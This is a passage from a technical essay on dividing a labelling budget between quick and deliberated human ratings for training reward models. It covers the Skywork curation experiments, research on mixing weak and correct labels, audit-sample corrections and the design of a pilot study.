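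A developer who expects noisy labels could therefore benefit from changing the training method alone. But the simulated rater erred most on close pairs and was more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. The experiment therefore contained no misleading items and can't show whether extra labels make up for errors that people share.

Those errors change the calculation. Suppose the developer wants to estimate how much a confident tone should count, and n labels of either kind give an estimate with a variance of 5/n. Quick raters overvalue confidence by b points and deliberators don't. Quick labels then have a mean squared error of b² + 5/n, and deliberated labels at ten times the price have one of 50/n, where n is the number of quick labels the budget could buy. The two are equal when

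n = 45 / b².

If quick labels have a bias of 0.3 points, deliberated labels become the better choice once the budget exceeds the cost of 500 quick ones. Even with a bias of 0.05 points, the break-even point is 18,000 quick labels, far fewer than the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF alone. This is the strongest argument for spending at least part of a large budget on deliberation. However, a reward model has to learn about thousands of features, some of them rare, and a small deliberated set may contain too few examples of each, so quick labels can still be valuable for covering them.

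#### What checking added in Skywork

Liu and colleagues come closest to directly testing the effect of effort per label. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs in different ways, then added each set to the same starting data. They scored the results by averaging over several tests of reward models.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | – |
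| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and criteria for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full checking rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full procedure gained eight times as much as plain labelling. The researchers had checked beforehand that reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of one another, so differences between the sets can't explain most of the gap. But annotators using the full procedure had better tools as well as more to do, and part of the gain may have come from the AI assistants, which a hurried rater could also use. A developer would need to divide each gain by the cost of the labels before choosing between the procedures.

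### Why curation is not deliberation

In another Skywork experiment, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their starting data, and the reward model did not improve. When they added checked and filtered pairs instead, it kept improving as the data grew. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on only about 290,000 of these curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

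This comparison did not test a few deliberated judgments against many quick ones. The researchers had put every pair with an original human label into the earlier stage, where people checked a portion of the data. The remaining 12 million pairs had no original human label, so the failure does not count against quick human ratings. People also did not deliberate over all 290,000 curated pairs. Curation included dropping some pairs, having AI models relabel others, and keeping labels on which several models agreed.

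When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and put the pairs back into the training data, the largest model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The discarded labels were evidently wrong more often than right, so reversing them improved the data without any new human judgments.

Human checking still helped. In a test on one round of data, filtering by AI models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI models similar examples that people had already checked added 0.9 points to the AI-only result. A developer might therefore get more from a deliberated label by using it to guide automatic labelling than by adding it to the training set as one more pair.

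### Combining cheap and expensive labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, directly studied how to divide a labelling budget. They assigned notional prices of $1 to a correct label and $0.10 to a weak, less accurate one. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of common-sense, science and reading tests. To make the weak labels, they trained Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small language model, on 8,000 correctly labelled examples of each task. They then trained the larger Llama-3 8B on weak labels, followed by correct ones.

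Averaged over five tasks, the best division went through three stages as the budget grew:

- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels, because the developer could not afford enough labels of either kind to finish training the model.
- From $256 to $512, a mixture was best. Weak labels taught the model most of what they could, and correct labels then improved it further.
- From $1,024, it was best to buy only correct labels.

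A more detailed comparison covers three of the tasks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column follows from the prices.

| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Weak share of labels | Weak share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% | 4% |
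| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

The best mixture at $1,025 still contained 30% weak labels, but these took only 4% of the money, so both this and the five-task result support spending almost everything on correct labels at that point. At $65, putting two examples into the prompt raised accuracy by five percentage points without any additional labels, because the examples helped the model use what it had already learned about the task.

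When a better small model made the weak labels, weak labels alone worked better and mixing had less of an advantage. The pattern was otherwise similar at other prices for weak labels.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 1,024 correct examples did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, reached 92% with about ten, the fewest its training service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence that the range of budgets where mixing helps shifts lower as models grow. If so, the case for using a small number of good labels should be even stronger for today's much larger models, at least on tasks they already understand.

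It is uncertain how far these results apply to hurried people, because a small model made all the weak labels. A small model errs where it lacks knowledge, and a stronger model that has the knowledge may not learn those errors. If hurried raters share a preference for long or confident answers, the stronger model would learn that bias much more easily, and correct labels would then have to undo it as well as add new information. The experiments also had clear right answers, whereas a reward model has to learn what people want.

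### Choosing which pairs deserve more time

A developer who has the budget to deliberate over only a few pairs might start with the ones the reward model is least certain about. In tests by Mallen and Belrose, choosing which items got correct labels this way raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257, but made no difference at the larger budgets. This method is slower because the developer has to train the model on weak labels first.

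Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found a similar advantage for preference pairs. They had a language model write eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions, predicted each answer's reward, and obtained labels only for selected pairs. Pairs with the closest predicted rewards improved the model more than random pairs did, and pairs with the furthest apart improved it less. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so every label was correct by definition. Human raters in a hurry might do worst on the close pairs, which strengthens the case for giving raters more time on them.

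Selecting pairs by the reward model's uncertainty won't catch every misleading item, however. If raters trust confident answers, a model trained on their ratings may assign a high probability that the story about "Berlinium" is better, and the developer would never select that pair for a second look. To find such errors, the developer has to include pairs with low uncertainty.

### Correcting quick ratings with an audit sample

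An audit sample is a random subset of the quickly rated items that other people also judge with deliberation. The simplest correction takes three steps:

1. Collect quick ratings of all the items.
2. Choose some items at random, have people judge them with deliberation, and calculate the average difference between the deliberated and quick ratings.
3. Add this difference to the average quick rating of the other items.

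With n audited items and N others, the corrected average has a variance of

Var(quick) / N + Var(deliberated − quick) / n.

Suppose quick raters accept 72% of 10,000 answers as accurate. Quick raters and deliberators then both judge another 200 answers as an audit. The quick raters accept 140. The deliberators reject 40 of those 140 and accept 10 that the quick raters had rejected, so they accept 110. The quick raters' acceptance rate in the audit is therefore 15 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 72% gives a corrected estimate of 57%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The uncorrected 72% has a standard error of less than half a point but is probably about 15 points too high.

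The audit alone gives an estimate of 55%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the 10,000 quick ratings have added almost nothing. A weighted average of the two estimates, with 54% of the weight on the corrected one, gives 56% and lowers the standard error to 3.0 points.

#### How much an audit can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no other unbiased method improves on this weighting for yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen items, unless it uses further information about the items. However many quick ratings the developer adds, they can't be worth more than multiplying the number of deliberated judgments by

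1 / (1 − R²),

where R is the correlation between quick and deliberated verdicts on the same item. In the example, R is 0.50, so 200 audited answers can be worth at most 268.

High agreement between the two kinds of verdict doesn't guarantee a large saving. If quick raters and deliberators each accept 95% of answers but their rejections are independent, they agree 90.5% of the time, yet R is zero and the quick ratings save nothing.

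Dorner and colleagues also prove that the multiplier can't exceed two if the quick judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates. For a model that answers 95% of questions correctly, quick raters would have to match the deliberated verdict on more than 95% of answers for a bigger saving to be possible. In tests with AI judges, the multiplier was usually below two and clearly exceeded it only when strong models judged a much weaker one. Dorner and colleagues write that the limits apply equally to biased crowdworkers. The exception is a task where judging is much easier than answering.

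These limits assume that quick ratings are free. If the developer has to buy them just for the estimate, then at the example's correlation they save money only when a deliberated judgment costs more than about 14 times as much as a quick one. When it costs 42 times as much, the best mixture saves about 11%. An audit makes most sense when the quick ratings already exist, for example because the developer has collected a training set.

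Subtracting 15 points from an average also doesn't identify which of the accepted answers were false, so the labels used to train a reward model stay the same. To correct those labels, the developer has to estimate how the difference between quick and deliberated ratings varies with features such as length and tone, then subtract each feature's contribution from the quick ratings. This works only for features the developer has measured. The audit also treats deliberated judgments as correct, so it can't detect mistakes that people still make after half an hour of deliberation.

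### A pilot before the main purchase

A small pilot can replace the assumed correlations with measured ones. The developer might draw 400 pairs at random from the material that needs labels and ask ten people to quickly score how much better one answer in each pair is than the other. Two more people would judge each pair independently, with the time and tools planned for the main project. The developer should recruit everyone from the same pool and randomly assign them to quick or deliberated judging, so that differences in expertise aren't mistaken for effects of time. Each person should judge only a small share of the pairs, so that one person's habits don't affect many results.

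To estimate the shared error, the developer splits each pair's ten quick raters into two groups of five, then subtracts one deliberator's score from the first group's average and the other deliberator's score from the second group's average. The product of these two differences, averaged over all 400 pairs, estimates the variance of the error that quick raters share. Random errors cancel because no person's score appears in both differences. If a single quick rater's score replaces both group averages, the same calculation gives the total error variance of one quick rating. Dividing the shared variance by this total gives ρ.

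The developer needs two deliberators because comparing both groups with one deliberator's score would put that person's mistakes into both differences, where they would look like an error that quick raters share. With the variances from the break-even example, a true shared error of 0.2 would appear to be 0.56. With separate deliberators it would appear to be 0.24, because only the error that deliberators share would still be added. The developer could measure that added error by including some pairs whose right answer is already known.

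With 400 pairs, the estimate of shared error would have a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.09 from one of 0.2. At $0.25 per quick rating and $2.50 per deliberated one, the pilot would cost $3,000. Labelling as many pairs as HH-RLHF has, with one quick rating each, would cost about $40,000.

The developer could use the same data to estimate two things that ρ does not measure. The share of pairs on which the quick majority and the deliberators prefer different answers roughly estimates how common misleading items are. If it were 10%, its standard error would be 1.5 percentage points. The developer can also check whether quick scores exceed deliberated ones by more when an answer is longer or more confident. For a training set with one label per pair, this check matters more than ρ because it estimates the bias b in the formula 45/b². If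 the planned budget is well below 45/b², the developer should buy quick labels and spread them over as many pairs as possible. If it is well above, the developer should buy mainly deliberated labels, with enough quick ones to cover the topics that the deliberated set misses.
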